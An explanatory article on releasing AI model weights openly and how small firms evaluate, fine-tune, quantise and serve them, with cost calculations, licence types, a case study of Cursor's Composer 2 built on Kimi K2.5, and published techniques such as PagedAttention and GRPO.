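# Releasing Frontier and Older AI Models Openly to Spread Gains to Smaller Firms and Specialised Industries

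## What would be released, and how is that meant to help smaller firms?

Releasing an AI model openly means publishing the files that other people need to run and change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those files private for their best models and sell access instead. Other laboratories, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, let anyone download theirs. Many technology companies, investors and researchers argue that releasing more models would help smaller firms and specialised industries, which cannot afford to train such models themselves and cannot fully control the ones they rent. Proposals differ on whether a laboratory would release its current model, a model it has already replaced, or only its tools and methods.

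### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a layered network of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had about 117 million weights. Today's downloadable models have from under a billion to nearly three trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

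During training, the developer's computers feed the network vast amounts of text, and a program adjusts the network's numerical weights a little at a time until it reproduces the patterns in that text. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* explains that running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes only the weights and the architecture (the plan of how the units connect), so users don't need the training text.

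The case for release rests on the difference in cost between the two steps. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, gives estimates of about $79 million for the training run behind GPT-4 in 2023 and about $490 million for Grok 4 in 2025. Inference costs many orders of magnitude less. A firm that downloads weights therefore gets the product of somebody else's training budget and pays only to run it. (A popular product can still run up a large bill, since the small cost recurs with every request.)

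The firm can rent the machines instead of owning them, or it can pay an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own hardware and sells access. Customers usually get this access through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. Sellers mostly charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Prices vary widely. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) lists a million tokens of output at $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and at $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.

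Someone who has the weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning. This means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task such as legal drafting or medical note-taking. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, researchers combined the two methods by fine-tuning LLaMA on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. The resulting model, Vicuna, conversed nearly as well as ChatGPT.

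### From closed service to full publication

There are several options between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, groups them into seven levels.

| Level of access, with examples | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing directly |
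| Hosted access (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through one particular application |
| API access (Anthropic's Claude 4) | Send requests from other software and build products on the answers |
| API access to fine-tuning (OpenAI's GPT-5) | Also adapt the model through the developer's service |
| Open weights (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Download the model, run it anywhere and alter it |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use (BigScience's BLOOM) | Also work with the training code and data, within the licence |
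| Weights, data and code, without limits | Use, study, alter and share all of it for any purpose |

The top four rows describe closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service run by the developer or a licensed partner. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of what its licence permits or whether the developer also publishes data and code.

Holding a model's weights gives a small firm much more control than renting a fine-tuned model. A firm that fine-tunes through an API still depends on the developer's prices, rules and decisions about when to retire the model. If it can download the weights instead, it can keep running the model for years, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Bengio and colleagues list this permanence among the dangers of release, because a developer who discovers a flaw cannot make everyone install the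 correction.

### Current models, older models and methods

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Most are closed. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis were closed on 1 September 2026, and the next four were open. Publishing the leading models' weights would let outsiders start from the most capable models on the market, provided they could run them. Size is an obstacle. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below.

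How much a small firm would gain also depends on the capability lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's ability. Bengio and colleagues, using 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, put the lag at up to a year. Mozilla, using the same group's index, puts it at about four months for September 2026. In December, the model-hosting company Hugging Face put it at two to five months on some benchmarks, according to 凤凰网科技.

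Here, an older model is one that its developer has replaced with a better one, whether or not it is still on sale. An outsider with its weights could run, fine-tune and keep it, just as with a newer model, though it would be less capable. A firm that had built a product on it could also keep using it after the developer shut down the service. But the short capability lag between free and closed models reduces its value for newcomers. If free models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a closed model whose weights are released a year after launch may well be less capable than models people can already download.

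Published tools and techniques give outsiders knowledge or software, but not a trained model. The standard example is the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers described in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. OpenAI built its first GPT on it a year later. Anyone could use the idea, but only those who could pay for training could turn it into a competitive model. Other parts of what a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* calls the "recipe" are more useful to a firm that already has weights: documentation of the data, training code and evaluation methods.

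### Why most "open-source" models are not open source

Companies and journalists often describe any downloadable model as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in 2024. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, but they must still describe it, including where it came from and how they selected and processed it.

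Most releases fail the definition's data requirement. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases in August 2026 and found none that supplied the required information. There are exceptions, mostly outside the large companies. Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that the missing data matters to small firms, because users without it may be unable to fully audit, adapt or secure a system, and they inherit the original developer's choices as defaults. This objection is stronger for auditing than for adaptation. DeepSeek published no training data for its R1 model, whose training made it avoid subjects that Chinese regulations restrict, but the American search company Perplexity removed or reduced that bias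 by fine-tuning the weights. For most commercial products, the weights and a licence that allows the use are probably enough.

### What licences allow

A licence sets the terms on which others may use the files. (The law has yet to settle whether weights need one at all.) The kinds that matter most to a business are these:

- Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow almost any use, including sale, with minimal conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counts 61.4% of the top 500 models in this group.
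- Capped licences are free up to a threshold of revenue or users, above which a company must negotiate. Meta's Llama 2 licence set the line at 700 million monthly users, which spared every small firm and caught the largest rivals.
- Non-commercial licences let people study and experiment with a model but not build a business on it.
- Responsible-use licences allow commercial use but forbid listed applications, such as certain kinds of surveillance or disinformation. BLOOM carries one.

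Even well-meant bans on particular uses conflict with the open-source definition, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. People also often mistake an approved licence for proof that a model is open source. Half of the ten most used models in an earlier Mozilla survey have licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, but an approved licence on the weights does not supply the missing data and code.

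Most of the popular models have permissive licence terms, which helps small firms, but the labels are not always reliable. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found 765 different licence labels on models, datasets and code, of which 495 matched no entry in the standard classifications. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes how buyers can be misled when an adapted model's label permits commercial use but the licence of the model it derives from forbids it.

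### The argument as four claims

The economic case for release is a chain, and a break anywhere spoils the conclusion:

1. Release lets smaller firms adapt a capable model.
2. Adaptation yields products that a rented model would not.
3. Those products reach industries that the laboratories neglect.
4. The gains stay with the firms and their customers.

The best-known statement of the case is Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), whose signatories also include Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They write that start-ups and established businesses can build on advanced models without training one from scratch. But firms that are allowed to use open models may still struggle to deploy them. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones,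 a gap that Mozilla attributes to poor tooling.

It is harder to establish whether adapting an open model yields anything new, because the proper comparison is with a good closed model that the firm could rent and perhaps fine-tune. Advocates point to control and cost. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* observes that each new frontier model has more of its behaviour fixed in weights that customers can neither see nor edit. On cost, *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that model bills drove the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Harvey already had its product, so this is evidence that open weights can make a business viable, not that they make new kinds of product possible. Interconnects'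 *What comes next with open models*, though sympathetic to open models, concedes that the best closed models are still better at most things. It says the opening for small open models is in repetitive, niche tasks, where they can be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper.

The letter's signatories expect AI to spread into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease by pointing a phone at a leaf, using a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Among large companies, Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open weights were far from the norm outside some niches, though more popular in highly regulated industries. But those industries are not necessarily neglected, since a bank may choose open weights to keep control of its data even while every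 laboratory competes for its business.

The Open Source Initiative cites Mozilla's finding that open models handle 20% of usage by tokens but take 4% of revenue. Their developers therefore seem to capture little of the value. It is unclear whether the rest goes to small firms or to companies such as Nvidia, which sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computers. Chips and computing power become more valuable when models are free. A report by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, notes the argument that investment in open models can lead to further market concentration.

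### Advocates and objections

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg argues that if only one business had superintelligent AI, it would outcompete all others, while general access would keep the economy dynamic. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) stress that open models reduce dependence on a few large platforms. The academic paper *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* says that open models substantially lower barriers to entry.

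The main safety objection comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in July 2026 that open weights are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. He opposes a ban on open models, calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other means.

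Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* raises a commercial objection, that investors who paid for frontier models need customers to pay for access. Its columnist doubted that Meta would soon open its new Muse Spark models. Within weeks, Meta had opened a different model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

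Some users of OpenAI's public forum also advocate publishing retired models. In a thread there titled *Open source deprecated models*, one participant replies that his former employer replaced an old line of valves with a modern one, and that publishing the old design would have been a huge mistake because it would have saved competitors years of research.

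## How does a small firm build a product from released weights?

A small firm that builds on an open-weight model starts with a network that is already trained. It still has to choose a model, find a machine to run it, connect it to the firm's own information, perhaps retrain a small part of it, and keep the result working. The analyst Zeus Kerravala, quoted by Gillin, summarises the process as "evaluate, fine-tune, quantize, deploy". He says most companies do this through Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models and which Nvidia bought in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. Trying out a model is cheap, but running one can cost more than the closed service it replaces, and usually does when a firm with little traffic uses its own server.

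### Choosing and testing a model

The most useful test of a model is to try it on the firm's own work. A company that wants to sort customer complaints can take a few hundred old ones, with the decisions its staff made, and run several models on them through an inference provider. That costs a few dollars and requires no download. The trial should include the closed model the firm would otherwise rent, and should record speed and price as well as accuracy.

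Published benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful a model will be. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the research team at Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that public coding tests tracked real usefulness only loosely. On two of these tests, the typical task changed 7 to 10 lines of code. Tasks collected from Cursor's own engineers' sessions changed a median of 181 lines, and their instructions were much shorter and vaguer. On one popular test, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3%, almost level with GPT-5 at 74.9%, although broader tests separated the two.

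Many jobs don't need the best model available. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business-software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models reach almost the same accuracy on enterprise tasks. DevRev built the benchmark behind that claim and sells software for those tasks, so other firms have reason to check it on their own tasks.

Accuracy may not settle the choice either. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Tanium, told Kulp that Chinese open-weight models tend to perform better, but that she did not know whether Tanium wanted to offer them to its customers. Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear, which makes software for IT departments, was less worried about political bias because his company was testing the models on technical jobs such as routing requests between tools. Both companies were still evaluating the models in August 2026. A firm also needs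 to read the licence at this stage. Meta's terms for its largest open model, Muse Spark Open, allow "many developers" to use it free, but not all.

### Deciding who runs it

Sending requests to an inference provider takes the least work. Renting or owning a server gives the firm more control over its data and over which version of the model it runs. Large companies mix these arrangements. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and has paid Alibaba nothing for them.

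Whether a given machine can hold a given model is a matter of multiplication:

**memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter**

Developers commonly publish a model's weights, also called parameters, at 16 bits (two bytes) each. At 8 bits, each weight takes one byte, and at 4 bits, half a byte. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the largest in Google's Gemma 3 family, therefore needs 54 GB at 16 bits but only about 13.5 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough for a good consumer graphics card.

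Muse Spark Open is at the other end of the range, with 816 billion parameters according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). At 8 bits, the weights alone take about 816 GB. An Apple Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip has at most 512 GB of memory, so Meta recommends using two, which have 1,024 GB between them. The remaining 208 GB has to hold the operating system and a cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. The rule therefore gives only a minimum, and a firm needs more memory than that to run the model.

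Even when a model fits in memory, its speed is limited by how fast the chip can read the weights. Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights (42 billion) to produce each token. All 816 billion must sit in memory, but the chip reads only about 42 GB of them per token at 8 bits. The M5 Ultra reads 1.2 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 29 tokens a second for a single user, or up to twice that if the two machines can split the reading evenly. That is fast enough for one programmer but too slow for a busy website.

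### Connecting the firm's documents

A downloaded model contains no information about the firm's contracts, manuals or customers. Firms usually supply it through retrieval, which does not change the weights. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the request for the model to use.

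Retrieval suits information that changes. If a price list is out of date, someone replaces the file and the next answer uses the new one, without any training of the model. The software can also show which passage an answer relied on and keep staff from seeing documents they aren't authorised to see. The drawback is that requests get longer. Five passages of 400 tokens add 2,000 tokens to every question. Retrieval also doesn't help when the search returns the wrong passage, so the firm needs to test the search separately from the model.

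Some products leave the searching to the model. Cursor's Composer 2 model can search a customer's code by exact text or by meaning, read the files it finds, and search again.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

Fine-tuning may help if the model has the right information but still gives answers in the wrong form or keeps misapplying the firm's categories. The simplest method adjusts every weight. This takes far more memory than running the model, because the training software must also store the direction of each weight's latest change and, usually, two running averages per weight.

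Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights, called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and learns a correction to it, so that the adapted model uses

**W + BA**

in place of W. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and only r columns, while A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid, so it can be added to W. The number r is the rank, and the person doing the training chooses it.

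At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 numbers each, so the firm trains 131,072 in total. The full matrix has 16,777,216, or 128 times as many. Training normally begins with B at zero, so BA is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the original. After training, the firm can add BA into W permanently, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original. It can also keep B and A in a small separate file, called an adapter, and load different adapters for different customers or tasks.

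In exchange for the saving, a rank-16 correction can change W only in a restricted way. This is often enough to teach the model a format, a style or a narrow task such as coding medical bills. A large body of new knowledge is harder to teach this way, and facts that change monthly belong in the documents anyway.

The computing for a small training job costs very little. Epoch AI calculates the cost of training by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. Suppose a firm trains the 27-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. Full training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and LoRA somewhat fewer, so the job needs at most 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Epoch puts the chip's peak at 989 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that peak and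 $2.50 an hour, the training takes under five hours and costs about $11.

Even a tenfold overrun would cost little more than $100. The larger expense is collecting 10,000 correct examples, then checking that the tuned model beats the untuned one on cases left out of the training data. A small firm without such examples can't make up for them by buying a better model, although it can sometimes use a larger model to draft them, if that model's terms permit it.

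### Compressing, deploying and maintaining it

Compression usually means quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Small groups of weights share a scaling factor to reduce the rounding error. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, which Cursor adapted for its own training, each block of 16 values has an 8-bit scale. This brings the total to 4.5 bits per value, so the 27-billion-parameter model would take about 15.2 GB rather than 13.5. Rounding can hurt performance on one task and not another, so the firm should rerun its original test on the compressed model. It should also rerun the test on a model hosted by an inference provider, because providers do not all run the same weights at the same precision.

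To deploy the model, the firm loads it into serving software such as vLLM, which accepts requests from the product and processes many at a time. Much of this software accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a product can often move from a closed model to an open one with a small change to its code. A firm can also move only some of its requests and keep a closed model for the hard cases. Nowlan told Kulp that SmartBear would send only some of its requests to an open-weight model, where the costs and benefits favoured it.

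Maintenance is easy to underestimate. Downloaded weights don't receive corrections automatically, so somebody at the firm has to watch for security problems, repair the serving software and decide when a newer model is worth adopting. The time needed to switch models can vary widely, even within one company. The delivery company DoorDash had made "non-trivial" deployments of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as those with at least $5,000 of computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It told congressional investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses to another model almost at once.

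Licences can also change between versions. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Few small firms are large enough for this to apply, but a firm that grows could be. The easiest way to prepare is to keep the test set, documents and training examples independent of any one model, so that the firm can reuse them with the next.

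### What it costs

A server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while a closed API and an inference provider both charge for use. The volume at which a server becomes cheaper is therefore

**break-even volume = fixed monthly cost ÷ price per million tokens**

with the answer in millions of tokens a month. Take a server with one data-centre graphics processor at $2.50 an hour. Over 730 hours, about a month, it costs $1,825. Against a service that charges $5 per million tokens it breaks even at 365 million tokens, and against one that charges $0.50 it breaks even at 3,650 million.

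Someone also has to maintain the server. If an engineer costs $12,000 a month and spends a quarter of their time on this, the fixed cost rises to $4,825 a month. The table shows the costs with and without the engineer, and the bill for a small firm that handles 500 support cases a day at 2,000 tokens each, or 30 million tokens a month.

| Price per million tokens | Firm's bill for 30 million | Break-even, server alone | Break-even with staff time |
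|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,500 | 36.5 million | 96.5 million |
| $5 | $150 | 365 million | 965 million |
| $0.50 | $15 | 3,650 million | 9,650 million |

The highest price is for Claude Fable 5's output, the middle one is a little above GLM-5.2's output price, and the lowest represents a small open model at an inference provider. Real bills also include input, which is cheaper. For example, if output is $2.50 and input is $0.50, a firm whose product reads four tokens for each one it writes pays an average of $0.90.

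For this firm, all three services are cheaper than the server, even the frontier model. Switching from the $50 model to the $5 model saves $1,350 a month and requires no hardware. Switching again to the $0.50 model saves another $135 a month, which would pay for very little of an engineer's time.

Those break-even figures also assume that the server can generate enough tokens. Spread evenly over a month, 365 million tokens is 139 a second and 3,650 million is 1,389 a second. An Nvidia H100 processor reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so with the 13.5 GB model it can generate at most about 248 tokens a second for one user. Serving many users at once can raise the total into the thousands if requests arrive steadily, because each read of the weights then serves several requests. But a small firm's requests mostly arrive in working hours. If they all fall within 176 hours a month,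 the server must generate about 576 tokens a second to reach the first figure and 5,760 to reach the second. One processor might well never break even against the $0.50 price.

A $1,825 server and a $5 service seldom run the same model, so comparing their prices can mislead. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and needs about 520 GB of memory at 4 bits. Running it takes eight 80 GB processors, which cost $14,600 a month at the same hourly rate. Against a price of $5 per million tokens, a firm would break even at 2,920 million tokens a month, before salaries. The fair comparison for the small server is with an inference provider that hosts the same small model for about $0.50 per million tokens.

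The calculation is different for bigger companies. IANS reports that Airbnb's customised Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If each takes 2,000 tokens, that is 15 billion tokens a month, several times the highest server-only figure in the table. The 2,000 is an assumption, and Airbnb's real figure could be well above or below it. Iz Beltagy, a research director at the Allen Institute for AI, told Kulp that open models become "a no-brainer for you to consider" once a company has substantial traffic and data from its users.

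Most small firms that want an open-weight model should therefore rent it from an inference provider. They should buy or rent a whole server only for a reason other than price, such as confidential data that may not leave the building or a site without a reliable connection. Fine-tuning can also be a reason. Some providers run a customer's LoRA adapter on shared machines, because the underlying model is the same for everyone, but a firm that alters all the weights will usually have to pay for dedicated machines.

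### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor is a coding tool in which an AI agent writes and fixes software at the user's request. Its maker, Anysphere, is not a small firm (it was valued at $29.3 billion in March 2026), but it has described in unusual detail how it built a product from another company's weights.

Cursor launched Composer 2 that month without saying where the model came from. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing the tool's traffic through his own server and reading the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an inference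 provider, under "an authorized commercial partnership". VentureBeat adds that Cursor may not at first have met the licence's requirement to credit Moonshot.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* names three models that Cursor considered, all Chinese: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi did best on questions about programming libraries, scoring 83.2% against GLM-5's 79.2% and DeepSeek's 68.9%. DeepSeek won the other two tests, which measured how well a model could reconstruct a file after many edits and how well it predicted Cursor's private code. Cursor picked Kimi because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on the company's systems. VentureBeat attributes the choice to American open models being too small or holding up badly under heavy retraining, which may be right, though the report does not mention it.

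Cursor deliberately ignored how well each candidate model already worked as a coding agent, because its own training would change that. Without further training, GLM-5 scored 42.7% on CursorBench, a test Cursor made from its engineers' sessions, while Kimi scored only 36.0%. A small firm that plans a light LoRA adjustment should instead choose the model that already does the job best, because the adjustment won't change the model's abilities much.

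Cursor then trained the model in two phases. The first was continued pretraining, which is more of the text prediction that had produced Kimi, on data that was mostly code. Most of this phase used passages of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage used 256,000 tokens to prepare the model for large projects, and a brief final stage trained it on selected coding tasks. Cursor also trained extra layers that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the finished model faster to run. To check that continued pretraining was worth the cost, the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model with three different amounts of it. The versions that predicted code better also did better in the training that followed.

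The second phase was reinforcement learning. The model tried each problem several times in a copy of the Cursor environment, with the same tools that customers have. Software scored the attempts, and training adjusted all of the model's weights to favour the better ones, whereas LoRA would have trained only a small correction added to the weights. Cursor also penalised wasted effort. If x is the effort already used, the penalty for one more unit is (1 + kx)⁻ᵠ, where k and q are settings that the researchers chose, so an unnecessary step adds a larger penalty on an easy task than it does hundreds of steps into a long one.

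Cursor gave special attention to teaching Composer 2 to summarise its own work, because a long coding job produces more text than the model can take in at once. The model learned to stop near its limit, write a summary of about 1,000 tokens and continue from that. A summary that left out something important tended to spoil the job, which lowered the reward. According to VentureBeat, Cursor says this approach produced half as many summarising errors as carefully written instructions did and used a fifth of the tokens.

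The scores below are Cursor's measurements, except that the Terminal-Bench figure for Claude comes from that test's public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

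Composer 2 nearly matched the best closed models of the day and beat Claude Opus 4.6 on two of the tests. The size of its improvement over Kimi is less certain. The gain is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor wrote and which resembles the training tasks by design. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests models on fixing reported faults in public software projects, the extra training added only 0.7 points to Kimi's published score of 73.0%. On Terminal-Bench, the gain over Kimi's published score was still about 11 points. Specialisation seems to have helped mostly on the kind of work that Cursor sells.

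Reinforcement learning appears to have taught the model something new. Cursor found that it raised both the model's average score and its best result over many attempts. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to pick solutions it could already find, but in that case the best result should have stayed flat.

The technical report gives no cost in dollars. Synopticon Research estimates that Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 cost about $8.8 million and that Cursor's additional training cost $26 million to $35 million. Epoch AI's formula, with the assumptions used above for LoRA, gives $9.0 million for Moonshot's training, so the estimate is reasonable for the costs it covers. The range for Cursor comes from Sanger's phrase "a 4× scale-up", which might or might not include the base. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the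 total computing went into the base and three quarters into Cursor's own training, which fits the $26 million figure. The true cost was probably higher, because the estimate leaves out salaries and failed experiments. The report lists 54 people on the research team and describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of simulated work environments.

The free weights saved Cursor perhaps a quarter of the computing, plus the time and skill needed to train a trillion-parameter model from scratch, but a competitive coding model was still expensive to build. A company with a few dozen staff could not repeat this project, but it could copy the method on a much smaller model or use the $11 version described earlier.

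Cursor launched Composer 2 at a low price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor launches Composer 2 AI coding model, based on Kimi K2.5*. Composer 2.5 kept the same prices and Kimi base but trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Outside testing supports the claims for Composer 2.5, which came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and second on cost per task, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. Cursor has also kept improving its models after release by using users' reactions as the training reward, at times shipping several new versions a day, but few small firms have enough users to try this.

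Cursor is now moving away from weights released by other companies. It began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times the computing power. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor, in July 2026, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and has since renamed the product Grok Build. Anysphere, Cursor's developer, has told a congressional inquiry that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). To drop those models, a firm without a parent company that trains its own would have to find another open model and repeat any training it had added.

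## What do published tools and techniques add?

A firm that switches from one open-weight model to another can keep its serving software, its training method and the code that lets the model use other programs. Laboratories and universities publish many of these tools and methods separately from any weights, and the tools and methods often stay useful after a particular model has fallen behind. They can also greatly reduce the hardware a firm needs. For example, a memory technique from 2023 let the same hardware handle two to four times as many requests as the best earlier software.

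### Serving more users from the same memory

A model's key-value cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model on a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. The weights took up about 65% of the memory and the cache nearly 30%. Each token needed 800 KB of cache, so a request of the maximum length, 2,048 tokens, needed about 1.6 GB.

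Earlier software reserved one continuous block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest possible answer. Most answers were much shorter, and other requests could not use the leftover space. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held actual tokens.

Their technique, PagedAttention, copies the way operating systems divide a computer's memory into pages:

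1. The software splits the cache memory into small blocks, each with room for a fixed number of tokens.
2. A new request gets only the blocks its text needs, which can be anywhere in memory.
3. As the answer grows, the software adds a block whenever the last one fills up.
4. When the answer is complete, its blocks become free for other requests.

With paging, a request wastes at most part of its last block. With 12 GB for the cache, the old method fits seven requests at 1.6 GB each. If the average request uses only 500 tokens, or 0.4 GB, paging fits about thirty. Several answers to the same prompt can also share the blocks that store the prompt. Measured throughput was two to four times that of the leading systems of 2023, with the same delay for users and no loss of accuracy. This gain is smaller than the increase in the number of requests that fit, because memory isn't the only limit.

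The researchers, mostly from American universities, published the technique in the free serving software vLLM. Luu (2026) calls vLLM the most widely used open-source program for running language models and says it supports more than 1,000 model designs (*Keeping vLLM Production Quality*). A firm that moves to vLLM from another modern program shouldn't expect the 2023 gain.

The testing behind vLLM may now be as valuable to a small firm as the original idea. In May 2026, version 0.20.0 broke one model on some of Nvidia's newer chips and slowed another badly, and the developers issued two emergency fixes within days. They now test speed and accuracy every night on several kinds of processor. Other companies donate much of the hardware, a fleet that Luu says is worth millions of dollars a year.

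### Reinforcement learning without a second model

Cursor used reinforcement learning to train Composer 2. In reinforcement learning, the training software has to compare each attempt's score with what is usual for that question, since a low score on a hard problem may still be better than usual. The standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the score, then compares the actual score with the prediction. The value model is typically as large as the model being trained, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

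DeepSeek's researchers found a way to do without it. Their paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares a model's answers with each other:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A reward model, or a program that checks the result, scores each answer.
3. The training software converts each score into an "advantage" with the formula below.
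4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

**advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation**

Suppose a model gives four answers, one right and three wrong, and the right one scores 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them.

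*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of three. For a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, that saves 54 GB for the value model's weights alone, plus the additional memory needed to train it. But GRPO usually needs more answers per question (DeepSeek generated 64), so the extra computing may offset some of a firm's memory savings.

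The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained this way scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 51.7% on the harder MATH test. At the time, no other open model with up to 70 billion parameters did as well. The training made the model answer correctly more often, but it didn't increase the share of problems it could solve at least once in many attempts. Cursor later got a different result with Composer 2, so the amount or kind of training may matter.

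DeepSeek still uses GRPO to train separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other subjects, then combines them into one model by distillation, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### Teaching a small model from a large one

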